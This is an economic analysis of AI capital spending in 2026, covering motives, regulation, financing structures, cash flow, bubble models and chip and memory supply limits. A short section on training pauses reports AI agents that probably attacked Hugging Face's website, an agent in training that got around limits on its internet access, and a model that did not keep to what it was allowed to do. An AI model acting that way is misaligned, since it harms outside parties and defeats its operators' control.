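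The companies with the largest budgets give shareholders a more ordinary reason for their AI spending. Fitzgerald counts mentions of superintelligence in their quarterly reporting and found none from Amazon or Google in October. Amazon's Andy Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity", but justified the spending by the sales he expects from Amazon's cloud business. He thinks the business could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $184 billion a year, so it would have to grow by 40 percent a year to get there in five years, or 18 percent a year to get there in ten.

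Meta has a research group called Superintelligence Labs, but its case to investors also depends on products. Meta expects the cost of running its AI model Muse to fall more than tenfold within a year, and expects Muse to then become profitable as sales grow. Executives may believe in superintelligence but prefer to talk about sales because shareholders can check them sooner.

OpenAI's commitments of about $750 billion and Anthropic's of about $895 billion are much stronger evidence of intent than speeches. But they don't show why the companies are spending the money, because the same compute can be used to try to build superintelligence or to answer customers' questions.

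The US government has also made statements without committing money. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies joined a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Gan notes that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The accord provides no funding, although a government worried about a rival's military power could fund AI on a scale no company could match.

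### How the same prospect can reduce spending

Governments would try to tax and regulate a payoff of trillions of dollars. If each of the two racing companies in the example thought there was an even chance that the government would seize the $490 billion prize, the prize would be worth $245 billion on average. Each company would then spend about $57 billion instead of $120 billion. A 50% tax on the prize would have the same effect.

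Taxes can also lower AI share prices by reducing the need for insurance against a singularity. In Chen's model, the government can tax the owners of AI after a singularity and give the money to the household. Suppose the tax is 30 percent, administration wastes 15 percent of the revenue, and the chance of a singularity is 0.5 percent a year. By the model's equations, the price of AI shares then falls from about 15 times their annual dividend to about 10. The household no longer becomes poorer in a singularity, so it pays less for protection. A tax on dividends, which the model does not include, would lower the price further.

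Regulation can delay the payoff from investment. If investors require a return of 15 percent and a new safety rule delays a product by a year, the product's expected profits are worth 13 percent less today. But some companies might invest more if they expect regulation, because they want to finish before the rules arrive or because the rules will keep new competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect companies already in the market.

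People who expect to lose from AI may demand limits on it. Chen argues that households may prefer to block AI even if they are more likely to gain than to lose, because they cannot insure against the loss. Chen acknowledges that the formal result behind this argument is wrong as written, but says it holds if the model leaves out the risk of human extinction.

Fear of catastrophe should make companies more cautious, but not as cautious as the danger warrants, because a company can lose no more than it owns, however much damage it does to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the general reasons that firms take too little care. It also describes a race for market share in the AI industry that distorts what companies spend on research.

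### The training pauses of 2026

Several AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026, mostly after safety failures. In July, OpenAI found that a group of its AI agents had probably attacked the website of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

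OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and some use of the company's most capable models. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

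On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the whole industry to develop AI capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon expressed support. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of development. Mark Zuckerberg did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

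Plans for data centers barely changed during these months. In Fitzgerald's tally, the four largest hyperscalers' combined guidance for 2026 was almost the same in October as in July. Microsoft cut its guidance slightly and blamed late deliveries.

Guidance for 2026 is weak evidence of how the pauses affected spending, since companies had probably ordered most of that year's equipment before the pauses began. Their comments about 2027 are more informative. At the end of October, a month after OpenAI's broader pause, Amazon and Alphabet still expected to spend much more in 2027. However, Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion in spending by the four companies assumes no serious "pacing" of the AI market.

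### Why a pause need not reduce orders for data centers

A company that pauses training can use its chips for something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. It could therefore give chips freed by a pause to waiting customers or to safety research.

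Even if the chips sat idle, a two-week pause would cost little compared with the price of the equipment, because two weeks is about 1 percent of the life of a chip that lasts four years. A company would also have little reason to cancel a data center it orders today, since the data center will open long after the pause ends. If the company does cancel, it may still have to pay under existing contracts.

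A long pause would be harder to absorb. Gan reports that in one leading laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. If the laboratory moved all of that compute to customers, they would have about 3.7 times as much as before. It might have to cut its prices sharply to find enough buyers, and some of the chips might not suit the work. Anthropic warns in its filing that its leased equipment could be poorly suited to its needs if they change.

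The effect of a pause also depends on its type. OpenAI's September pause covered some use of its most capable models as well as training, so the company could not have switched all the affected chips from training to running those models. Shelving a finished model can also reduce sales, although OpenAI's flat run rate in the autumn was reportedly due to the weak reception of a later model, GPT-6.2.

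A pause in AI development would affect orders most by changing what investors expect. Investors who think a pause will last a few weeks can still expect the same payoff slightly later. If they instead expected governments to hold AI near its present level for ten years, they would have to justify new data centers almost entirely by sales of existing AI services.

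## How the spending is financed and what happens if expectations are wrong

Investors' expectations affect AI spending more than they did in 2023 because the largest spenders now need investors' money. For years, the hyperscalers paid for data centers mostly with cash from advertising, shopping and cloud services. By the autumn of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow, meaning their capital expenditure exceeded the cash from their operations. A company in this position has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Its choice affects who loses money if AI earns less than expected, and who can stop the spending.

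### Where the money comes from

A company can spend its own profits without outside approval, and its existing shareholders bear any loss. To spend more, it can sell bonds, which pay fixed interest and give the lender a claim on the whole company. Alphabet can therefore use Google's advertising profits to repay bonds it sold to buy chips.

The hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly for terms of over five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. That equals about a quarter of their capital expenditure that year, although some of the money may have repaid older debt. The price of insurance against a default by these companies also rose, especially for those with lower credit ratings. BIS attributes this to the volume of new debt and to doubts about what the projects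 will earn.

A hyperscaler can also rent a data center that another company builds. The landlord borrows most of the cost, and the tenant's rent repays the loan. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a finding by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have promised about $970 billion in rent, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets. AI developers depend on these promises too. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support such large projects alone, so they rent computing power from hyperscalers that lenders trust.

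Much of the landlords' money comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies on behalf of insurers and other large investors. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the hyperscalers' new computing capacity will cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, and that outside investors will supply more than half of the money. Private credit would supply about $800 billion and corporate bonds about $200 billion. Another $150 billion would come from structured finance, in which a financial company bundles loans or rents and sells claims on them. The bond figure already looks low, since the hyperscalers sold half that amount in 2025.

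Companies can also sell new shares. The buyers have no right to repayment, so a company can spend the money on risky projects without risking default. Alphabet had spent years buying back its own shares, but in June it announced plans to raise about $85 billion in its first share sale in more than two decades, according to Financial Express' *Why Google shares plunged over 10%*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, The Paypers reported.

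Suppliers also provide some of the money, as Nvidia did for Anthropic at the time of the listing. A chip supplier can take more risk than a bank. Suppose it invests $100 million in a developer that spends the money on the supplier's chips, which cost $40 million to make. If the developer fails, the supplier loses only the $40 million it spent making the chips, whereas a bank would lose the full $100 million. But if a supplier finances many of its customers and they fail together, it would lose both its investments and their future orders.

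### How a project company keeps debt off Meta's balance sheet

Meta's Hyperion data center shows how a hyperscaler can use borrowed money without reporting the debt as its own. Hyperion will have a capacity of about 2 gigawatts and cost around $30 billion. Meta initially owned the whole project but sold 80 percent of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025.

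Beignet will own the data center and rent it to Meta from 2029, using the rent to repay its $27 billion debt by 2049. Because Beignet is a separate company, that debt is not Meta's. Debt makes up about 90 percent of the project's value, compared with 25 percent on Meta's own books.

Lenders wanted twenty years of reliable rent, but Meta wanted to be able to leave if its needs changed. They settled on five leases of four years each, with a guarantee. If Meta leaves at a renewal date, the data center goes up for sale, and Meta must pay any shortfall below an agreed minimum price. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the best offer were $12 billion, Meta would pay $8 billion.

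Meta therefore bears most of the loss if it leaves. Blue Owl could also lose its stake, because owners get only what is left after Beignet repays its lenders. The lenders lose money if the guarantee is smaller than the remaining debt, or if Meta cannot pay. A collapse in demand for AI could make Meta leave, lower the price of the building and leave Meta short of cash in the same year.

Under American accounting rules, Meta does not yet have to report either the future rent or the guarantee as debt, although Van Nieuwerburgh notes that Meta is certain to owe one or the other. The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing".

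Beignet pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference adds up to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, which Meta pays through higher rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the cost to protect its credit rating and share price, since investors value it more like a software company than an owner of infrastructure. The right to leave early is also worth something to Meta, but the guarantee removes much of that value.

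The $30 billion probably does not include the chips. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates for a smaller site, buildings and power equipment for 2 gigawatts would cost about $26 billion, and the computing hardware another $56 billion. Hyperscalers generally buy the hardware with their own money, and outside lenders finance the buildings. This protects lenders from owning chips that quickly become obsolete, but an AI data center without chips may still be hard to sell.

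Landlords whose tenants give no such guarantee face a larger risk. Hyperscalers own many data centers and rent others, so if demand falls, they can move their work into their own buildings and let the leases expire.

### Cash flow in the third quarter of 2026

Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion for July to September. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Amazon (2026) reported minus $42.4 billion, but that figure covers the twelve months to September, so it is not directly comparable with the other two, which are quarterly. Microsoft's free cash flow remained positive.

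Amounts in billions of dollars (Amazon's capital expenditure and Alphabet's operating cash follow from the other two figures in their rows):

| Company | Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Spending cut needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Twelve months | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 20% |
| Alphabet | Third quarter | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 18% |
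| Meta | Third quarter | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 6% |

Amazon's free cash flow fell quickly. It was $14.8 billion over the twelve months to September 2025, and Amazon (2026) reported $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March 2026. The twelve-month figure then fell to minus $7.6 billion in June and minus $42.4 billion in September. The drop between June and September means that third-quarter free cash flow was about $35 billion lower than a year earlier.

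These shortfalls don't mean that the businesses are losing money. Amazon's operations brought in 29 percent more cash than a year earlier, and its operating profit margin was the highest in its history. But the shortfall grows even if cash and spending rise at the same rate. If both rose by 29 percent next year, Amazon's shortfall would widen from $42 billion to $55 billion. If spending rose by 40 percent while cash still rose by 29 percent, it would be about $78 billion.

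Alphabet's gap will probably widen sooner. To meet its forecast for 2026, it must spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations bring in the same cash as in the third quarter, it will be short by $21 billion to $31 billion. Meta has more time because it held $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover a quarterly gap of $2.12 billion for almost ten years if it paid no dividends and spending stayed the same.

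### Alphabet's record share fall

Alphabet's shares fell 12.64 percent on October 29, the day after it published its results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). This was its largest one-day percentage fall and erased nearly $500 billion of market value. Among companies listed in the United States, only Nvidia had lost more value in a day, about $593 billion in January 2025, according to International Business Times' *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* (2026).

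AI spending was only one of the likely causes of the fall in Alphabet's shares. Revenue from search and related advertising grew 12 percent to $63.3 billion, but analysts had expected about $65 billion. Earnings per share were $2.12 instead of the expected $3.02. Losses on investments, mainly Alphabet's stake in SpaceX, accounted for 55 cents of that 90-cent gap. Technology shares also fell broadly that day (CNA, *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years*, 2026).

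Reactions to the other companies' results suggest that spending did matter to investors. Amazon's shares fell as much as 7 percent in late trading even though its cloud sales beat forecasts. Meta's shares lost 10 percent in the days after it told investors that it would invest even more in AI. Microsoft's shares, by contrast, ended October 29 down only 0.2 percent, and Love and Soper say the company had kept its spending in check. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of spending from the effects of everything else in their results.

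The fall in Alphabet's shares had little direct effect on its ability to raise money. To raise $85 billion after the fall, it would have to sell about 14 percent more shares than it would have the day before. But the company was still worth roughly $3.4 trillion, so the new shares would equal only about 2.5 percent of it. Alphabet had not changed its 2026 spending forecast as of mid-November.

### When lenders set the limit

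Managers and shareholders may want to continue a project that lenders will no longer finance, because lenders do not share in the gains from a very large success. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has an equal chance of being worth $250 million or $40 million in a year. Its average value is $145 million, so a shareholder who can afford the loss may want to go ahead.

A lender who provides $80 million at Beignet's interest rate of 6.58 percent would receive about $85 million if the project succeeds and $40 million if it fails. The average is less than $63 million. To earn an average return of 5 percent, the lender would have to charge 60 percent interest. The project could repay a loan of $38 million at 5 percent even if it fails, but shareholders would have to provide the other $62 million.

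Higher interest rates alone would not reduce AI spending much. By Wachter and Wachter's rule, chips have to earn 40 cents a year for each dollar spent on them. If the required return rose by one percentage point, they would have to earn 41 cents, and firms would want about 4 percent less capital. Losing access to outside funding would have a larger effect. If Alphabet had no savings and could neither borrow nor sell shares, then however much its managers believed in AI, it would have to cut its capital expenditure by 18 percent.

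Lenders can therefore be the first to stop a company's spending if it has used up its cash, cannot sell shares on acceptable terms and has too little income outside AI to support more debt. Microsoft is far from this point, but OpenAI and the smaller data-center companies are much closer because they have no large, profitable older business. A hyperscaler can help a weaker company borrow more by promising to rent its data center, but that adds to the hyperscaler's own commitments.

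Lenders may also stop lending because of their own problems. A landlord who finances a building that lasts for decades with a five-year loan has to refinance when the loan comes due. Private credit funds that have lost money elsewhere may refuse to renew it, even if the tenant has always paid on time. The BIS lists this danger along with sudden payments under guarantees, and notes that banks are exposed because they provide funding lines to the project companies.

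Data centers also offer less protection from a general market fall than they once did. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that when the stock market moves 10 percent, the shares of data-center landlords now move about 10 percent, up from about 5 percent in the past. An investor who bought these shares for steady rent could therefore lose money on them at the same time as on the rest of a portfolio.

### How a temporary overvaluation could leave lasting capital

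Even if investors are too optimistic about AI, the equipment they finance may be worth having. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026, revised in July), the MIT economist Caballero models how this could happen. His model economy has two stable long-run outcomes, one with little capital and hardly any use of AI, and another with much more capital, in which AI does a large share of the work.

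The high-capital outcome can sustain itself because AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more as they grow richer. The more they want to save, the lower the return they will accept:

required return = ρ / (1 + θW)

Here W is the owners' wealth, ρ is the return they would require if they had no wealth, and θ measures how strongly wealth increases their wish to save. If ρ is 6 percent and θ is 0.5, owners with wealth of 1 require a 4 percent return, and owners with wealth of 2 require 3 percent. Capital that earns too little to be worth keeping in a poor economy can therefore be worth keeping in a richer one.

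Between the two outcomes is a tipping point. An economy that starts with little capital does not cross it if investors value capital correctly, because the return they require is still too high. Optimism can carry it across. In the model, investors mistakenly think that AI capital earns an extra return, so they bid up its price, and the higher price leads companies to build more:

growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

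The price q is the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it, δ is the depreciation rate, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to q. Suppose ψ is 0.5 and δ is 10 percent a year. Investment then just offsets depreciation when equipment that costs $100 to replace has a market value of $122. If optimism raises that value to $150, the capital stock grows by about 10 percent a year.

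Investors gradually learn that the extra return is not there. Their belief after t years is

x = x₀ / (1 + h × t)

where x₀ is the initial belief and h is the initial speed of learning. Suppose they start out expecting an extra 6 percentage points a year, the boom continues only while they expect at least 3, and the economy needs four years to reach the tipping point. If h is 0.2, they still expect 3.3 points after four years, and the economy gets there. If h is 1, their belief falls to 3 points after only one year, and the boom ends too early. (In the full model, the belief needed to keep the boom going shrinks as the economy installs AI capital.)

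If the boom lasts long enough, the value of $100 of equipment might drop from $150 to $130. That is still above $122, so companies keep building, but more slowly. If the boom ends too early, the value might drop to $115. Companies then stop replacing some of the equipment that wears out, and the capital stock shrinks back toward its original size.

In a justified boom, the equipment would eventually earn enough to support its $150 price. In a pure bubble, people pay $150 for an asset only because they expect to resell it for more, and it need not produce anything. Caballero's investors own productive equipment but overestimate what it will earn. Their mistake still changes the economy, because it leads to investment that makes owners richer and lowers the return they require.

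In the model, the owners of capital bear the cost, because they consume less while they finance the boom and buy at prices that later fall. Wages never drop below their starting level, and they end up higher if the boom succeeds, although workers receive a smaller share of total income. This result depends on the model having no unemployment, banks or defaults, and on workers owning no shares. In a real crash, people could lose their jobs or pensions even if they had not chosen to invest in AI.

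Caballero's figures are illustrations rather than estimates, so investors cannot use them to judge how close the economy is to a tipping point, or whether one exists. If richer owners did not accept lower returns, there would generally be only one long-run outcome. Caballero cites a study that found long-term interest rates fall when companies release major AI models, which could mean that investors expect the high-capital outcome. But rates could also fall because investors become more worried about the future and buy safe government bonds.

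Alphabet's recent record does not fit the model closely. Its market value fell by roughly 30 percent from May to the end of October, but the company raised its spending forecast in July and kept it in October. In the model, investment responds to share prices at once, but real companies order equipment far ahead, so a fall in share prices may take a year or more to reduce what they build.

### Railroads and the telecommunications boom

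Earlier investment booms can show what remains after investors lose money. Van Nieuwerburgh compares their size in the United States:

| Boom | Years | Average investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI data centers (projection) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

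The last row assumes that companies build all 200 gigawatts they have announced or planned, at a cost of about $8.2 trillion. The telecommunications figure is Van Nieuwerburgh's average over eight years, so it is lower than the 1.5 percent that Wachter and Wachter give for the peak.

The Northern Pacific Railway shows how lenders can limit investment. Its banker, Jay Cooke & Company, could not sell enough of the railroad's bonds and failed in September 1873, which set off a financial panic. Construction stopped, and the railroad went bankrupt in 1875. Later investors financed the completion of its line to the Pacific Northwest, which opened in 1883. Despite the panic, the American rail network grew from about 53,000 miles of track in 1870 to about 93,000 in 1880.

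The telecommunications boom ended in a similar way for many investors. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber-optic network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. A Singapore company then bought a majority stake for $250 million. The network stayed in service, and its new owners could make money at prices too low to have repaid the people who built it.

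Both cases support Caballero's point that equipment can remain useful after its price collapses, but they are weak evidence for the rest of his model. Companies may have kept building railroads because railroads were profitable, without any tipping point. The cases also don't show that overvaluation was necessary, since investors with more accurate expectations might have built much of the same network later and with smaller losses.

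The fiber network survived because cable can stay in the ground for decades with little further spending. In Caballero's model, by contrast, equipment wears out continually, and the capital stock lasts only because owners find it worth replacing. AI chips are closer to the equipment in the model, so a failed AI boom could leave much less behind than the telecommunications boom did.

### What would remain of an AI boom

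Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI data center costs $8.2 billion, of which $2.6 billion goes to buildings and power equipment and $5.6 billion to computing hardware. If the buildings and power equipment lose 5 percent of their value each year, the hardware loses 25 percent, and the owner replaces nothing, the data center would lose about $1.5 billion of its value in the first year.

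Remaining value in billions of dollars:

| Years after opening | Buildings and power equipment | Computing hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The assets lose more than half of their value in four years, and after eight years buildings and power equipment make up three quarters of what is left. The table is based on sustained demand, so the resale value could be much lower in a crash. The mix of assets also differs between companies. Alphabet planned to put about 60 percent of its 2026 capital spending into servers and 40 percent into data centers and networking, according to S&P Global (2026).

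Fast depreciation also makes Caballero's tipping point harder to reach. To illustrate with his formula and numbers chosen here, suppose ρ is 6 percent, ψ is 0.5, and AI capital with a replacement cost of $1 earns 10 cents a year. If depreciation rises from 5 to 6 percent a year, the economy needs more than twice as much capital to reach the tipping point. If depreciation exceeds about 8.4 percent, the high-capital outcome disappears because the capital earns too little to pay for its own replacement.

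If the chips lose 25 percent a year, they would have to earn much more than 10 cents. Wachter and Wachter's figure of 40 cents suggests that investors expect them to. If the chips do earn that much, owners will keep replacing them, so the stock can stay large even though each chip is short-lived. If they earn much less, owners will stop buying, and most of the computing capacity could be obsolete within a few years.

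If the boom fails, the knowledge it produced may still outlast the chips. Developers could keep the algorithms and training methods they discovered, and cheap computing power from bankrupt owners would help researchers for a while. Caballero's model does not include these benefits, so it may understate what a failed boom leaves behind.

Data center buildings last a long time, but they are hard to reuse. A modern AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for an older rack of ordinary servers, and needs liquid cooling. Future chips may need a different kind of cooling, which could make today's buildings expensive to adapt. A remote site built for training may also be too far from users for services that need fast responses.

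The grid connection may keep its value best, because getting one can take several years and a new owner could use the power for whatever chips are current. A buyer who paid $1 billion for the buildings and power equipment in the example would save $1.6 billion compared with building them, and would avoid the wait for power. The buyer would still have to spend billions on chips, so even a cheap site would attract few AI companies unless they expected enough customers.

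## Limits set by chips, electricity and construction time

Even if a company has plenty of money, the chips, buildings and electricity it wants may not exist yet. When supply is slow to grow, extra spending raises prices as well as quantities. If spending on equipment doubles and prices rise 25 percent, buyers get only 60 percent more equipment, because 2 divided by 1.25 is 1.6. If supply could not grow at all, prices would double and buyers would get no extra equipment.

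Higher prices already take up a noticeable share of AI budgets. In April 2026, Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion during the year, including $25 billion due to higher memory prices (余, 2026, *〈財報〉微軟雲端成長僅小勝、記憶體漲價影響全年資本支出 盤後震盪走低*). Microsoft therefore expected to pay about 15 percent more than the $165 billion the same equipment would have cost at the old prices.

The extra money goes to suppliers. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix had revenue of $78.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of $62.1 billion, about 80 percent of revenue (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Suppliers can use such profits to build factories, so high prices now can lead to more compute later.

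### The machines that make chips

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and each costs about $200 million. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) says ASML shipped 44 of its main EUV model in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026. If ASML then raises capacity by 30 percent a year, it could make about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

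In October, ASML said that this would not fully meet demand in either year. It may add about a dozen machines to the 2028 figure, and it now asks customers for large down payments, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030. The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026) reports that ASML is holding off on those orders while it checks whether the customers will be ready and whether it can deliver.

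The same article puts the usual wait for chipmaking equipment at 18 months to two years. ASML is building a second campus in the Netherlands, but the first phase is not due to be finished until 2029, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026).

The number of chips the world can make depends on all the machines in use, so it keeps growing even in years when ASML's output does not. Chipmakers can also get more from each machine. ASML sells upgrades for machines already in factories, and a model due in early 2027 can process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, an increase of 13 percent without using more floor space or waiting for a new building.

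### Chip factories

Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for making advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. TSMC used to have four or five factories under construction at a time. It is now trying to build and equip about 20, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* (2026). TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, and analysts on average expect $75 billion for 2027.

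AI companies have so far got more logic chips without waiting for these factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* estimates that the four leading designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of advanced logic capacity in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and personal computers. If the AI share doubled to 22 percent, AI companies would get twice as many logic chips from existing factories, and other buyers would lose about an eighth of theirs. AI companies can outbid phone makers for this capacity, but each further doubling would take far more from other buyers. Epoch AI expects logic capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

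TSMC also has to judge whether the demand will last, because a new factory takes many years to earn back its cost. It has sent teams to the United States to look at data centers under construction and their power supply, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the cloud companies were ready and that TSMC would expand at full speed. If the teams had found half-built data centers with no electricity, TSMC would have had a reason to expand more slowly, and a power shortage could have led to a chip shortage a few years later.

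### Memory and packaging

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*. SK Hynix makes about 57 percent of the world's HBM.

SK Hynix and its parent, SK Group, have given increasingly gloomy forecasts of memory supply. In March 2026, SK Group's chairman said that the industry's supply of memory wafers was more than 20 percent below demand and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, 2026). In July, SK Hynix's chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history (CNA, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027*, 2026). In October,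 the company warned that the shortage could persist through 2030.

SK Hynix benefits when customers believe these forecasts, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. The contracts are better evidence than the forecasts, and by October they covered more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Investors seem less certain that demand will last. SK Hynix's shares were just over 50 percent below their mid-year peak, which Ganglani attributes to fears that AI spending will slow.

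SK Hynix has enough money to expand faster than it is. It plans to spend at least $30 billion on capacity in 2026, less than half of its operating profit for the third quarter alone. It also plans to return about $75 billion to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-off investment gain. The company may be unable to get factories and machines any sooner. It may also be cautious, since a plant it starts today could open just as demand falls.

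Most of the large new memory and logic chip plants will open in 2027 or later. The dates below come from The Korea Times, Tom's Hardware and 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

| Plant | Product | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, second Arizona factory | Logic | Third quarter of 2027 |
| SK Hynix, first Yongin factory | Memory | October 2027 |
| TSMC, additional Tainan factory | Logic | First half of 2028 |
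| TSMC, second factory in Japan | Logic | 2028 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5 | Memory | By 2028 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | HBM | 2028 or later |

Until then, AI companies get more memory partly by taking it from other buyers, as they do with logic chips. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that the price of consumer memory rose more than 170 percent in a year as AI firms outbid everyone else. In February, the research firm Gartner predicted that personal computer shipments would fall 10.4 percent in 2026 and smartphone shipments 8.4 percent.

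Advanced packaging, which joins the logic chip to its memory, is becoming less scarce. TSMC's version, CoWoS, was the supply chain's main bottleneck in 2024 and 2025. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects the shortfall to shrink from about 20 percent of demand in early 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year. But more packaging capacity adds little compute if memory is still short. If packaging capacity rises 40 percent and memory supply only 20 percent, AI companies can finish only about 20 percent more chips of the same design.

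### What Chinese money cannot buy

Export restrictions bar Chinese companies from buying EUV machines and the more advanced models of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They can still buy less advanced equipment, and they buy a lot of it. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, or roughly €9 billion, much of it from factories that make older types of chips.

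Under the restrictions, a Taiwanese chipmaker that doubles its equipment budget can order EUV machines and eventually get them, while a Chinese chipmaker that does the same can only buy more of the permitted machines or pay for research into a domestic alternative. Chinese firms can print finer circuits with older machines by exposing each wafer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. The same money therefore buys less advanced compute in China, and the gap will probably persist until Chinese firms can make EUV machines themselves.

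The United States has also restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Tom's Hardware mentions a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, that could further limit sales of chipmaking equipment, though its effect on ASML's sales in China is hard to predict.

### Data centers and Microsoft's late deliveries

In March 2026, the United States had about 50 gigawatts of data-center capacity and another 36 gigawatts under construction, according to estimates Van Nieuwerburgh uses. A typical large data center takes one to two years to build.

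Even a company with plenty of money can run short of data center capacity. In October 2025, Microsoft was limiting new subscriptions to its cloud service in northern Virginia and Texas, and expected to do so into the first half of 2026, according to Patria.cz's *Datová centra Microsoftu jsou pod tlakem. Kapacita nestačí ani po rekordních investicích* (2025). Microsoft had added more than two gigawatts of capacity over the previous year. It also rented computing power from neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI), which promised to have it ready sooner.

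Some of that capacity then arrived late, which led to the $5 billion cut in Microsoft's 2026 guidance. The company had expected to spend $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects the missing capacity in the first half of 2027 and says spending will accelerate then. If so, Microsoft has only postponed the $5 billion in spending.

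The delay accounts for only part of the fall in Microsoft's forecasts since April. The first $15 billion, from $190 billion to $175 billion, came from an accounting change in July, according to CNA's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates as cash keeps flowing from AI* (2026). Microsoft kept its plans the same but began to assume that data centers last 25 years instead of 15, which takes more of its future leases out of reported capex.

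### Electricity and the queue for the grid

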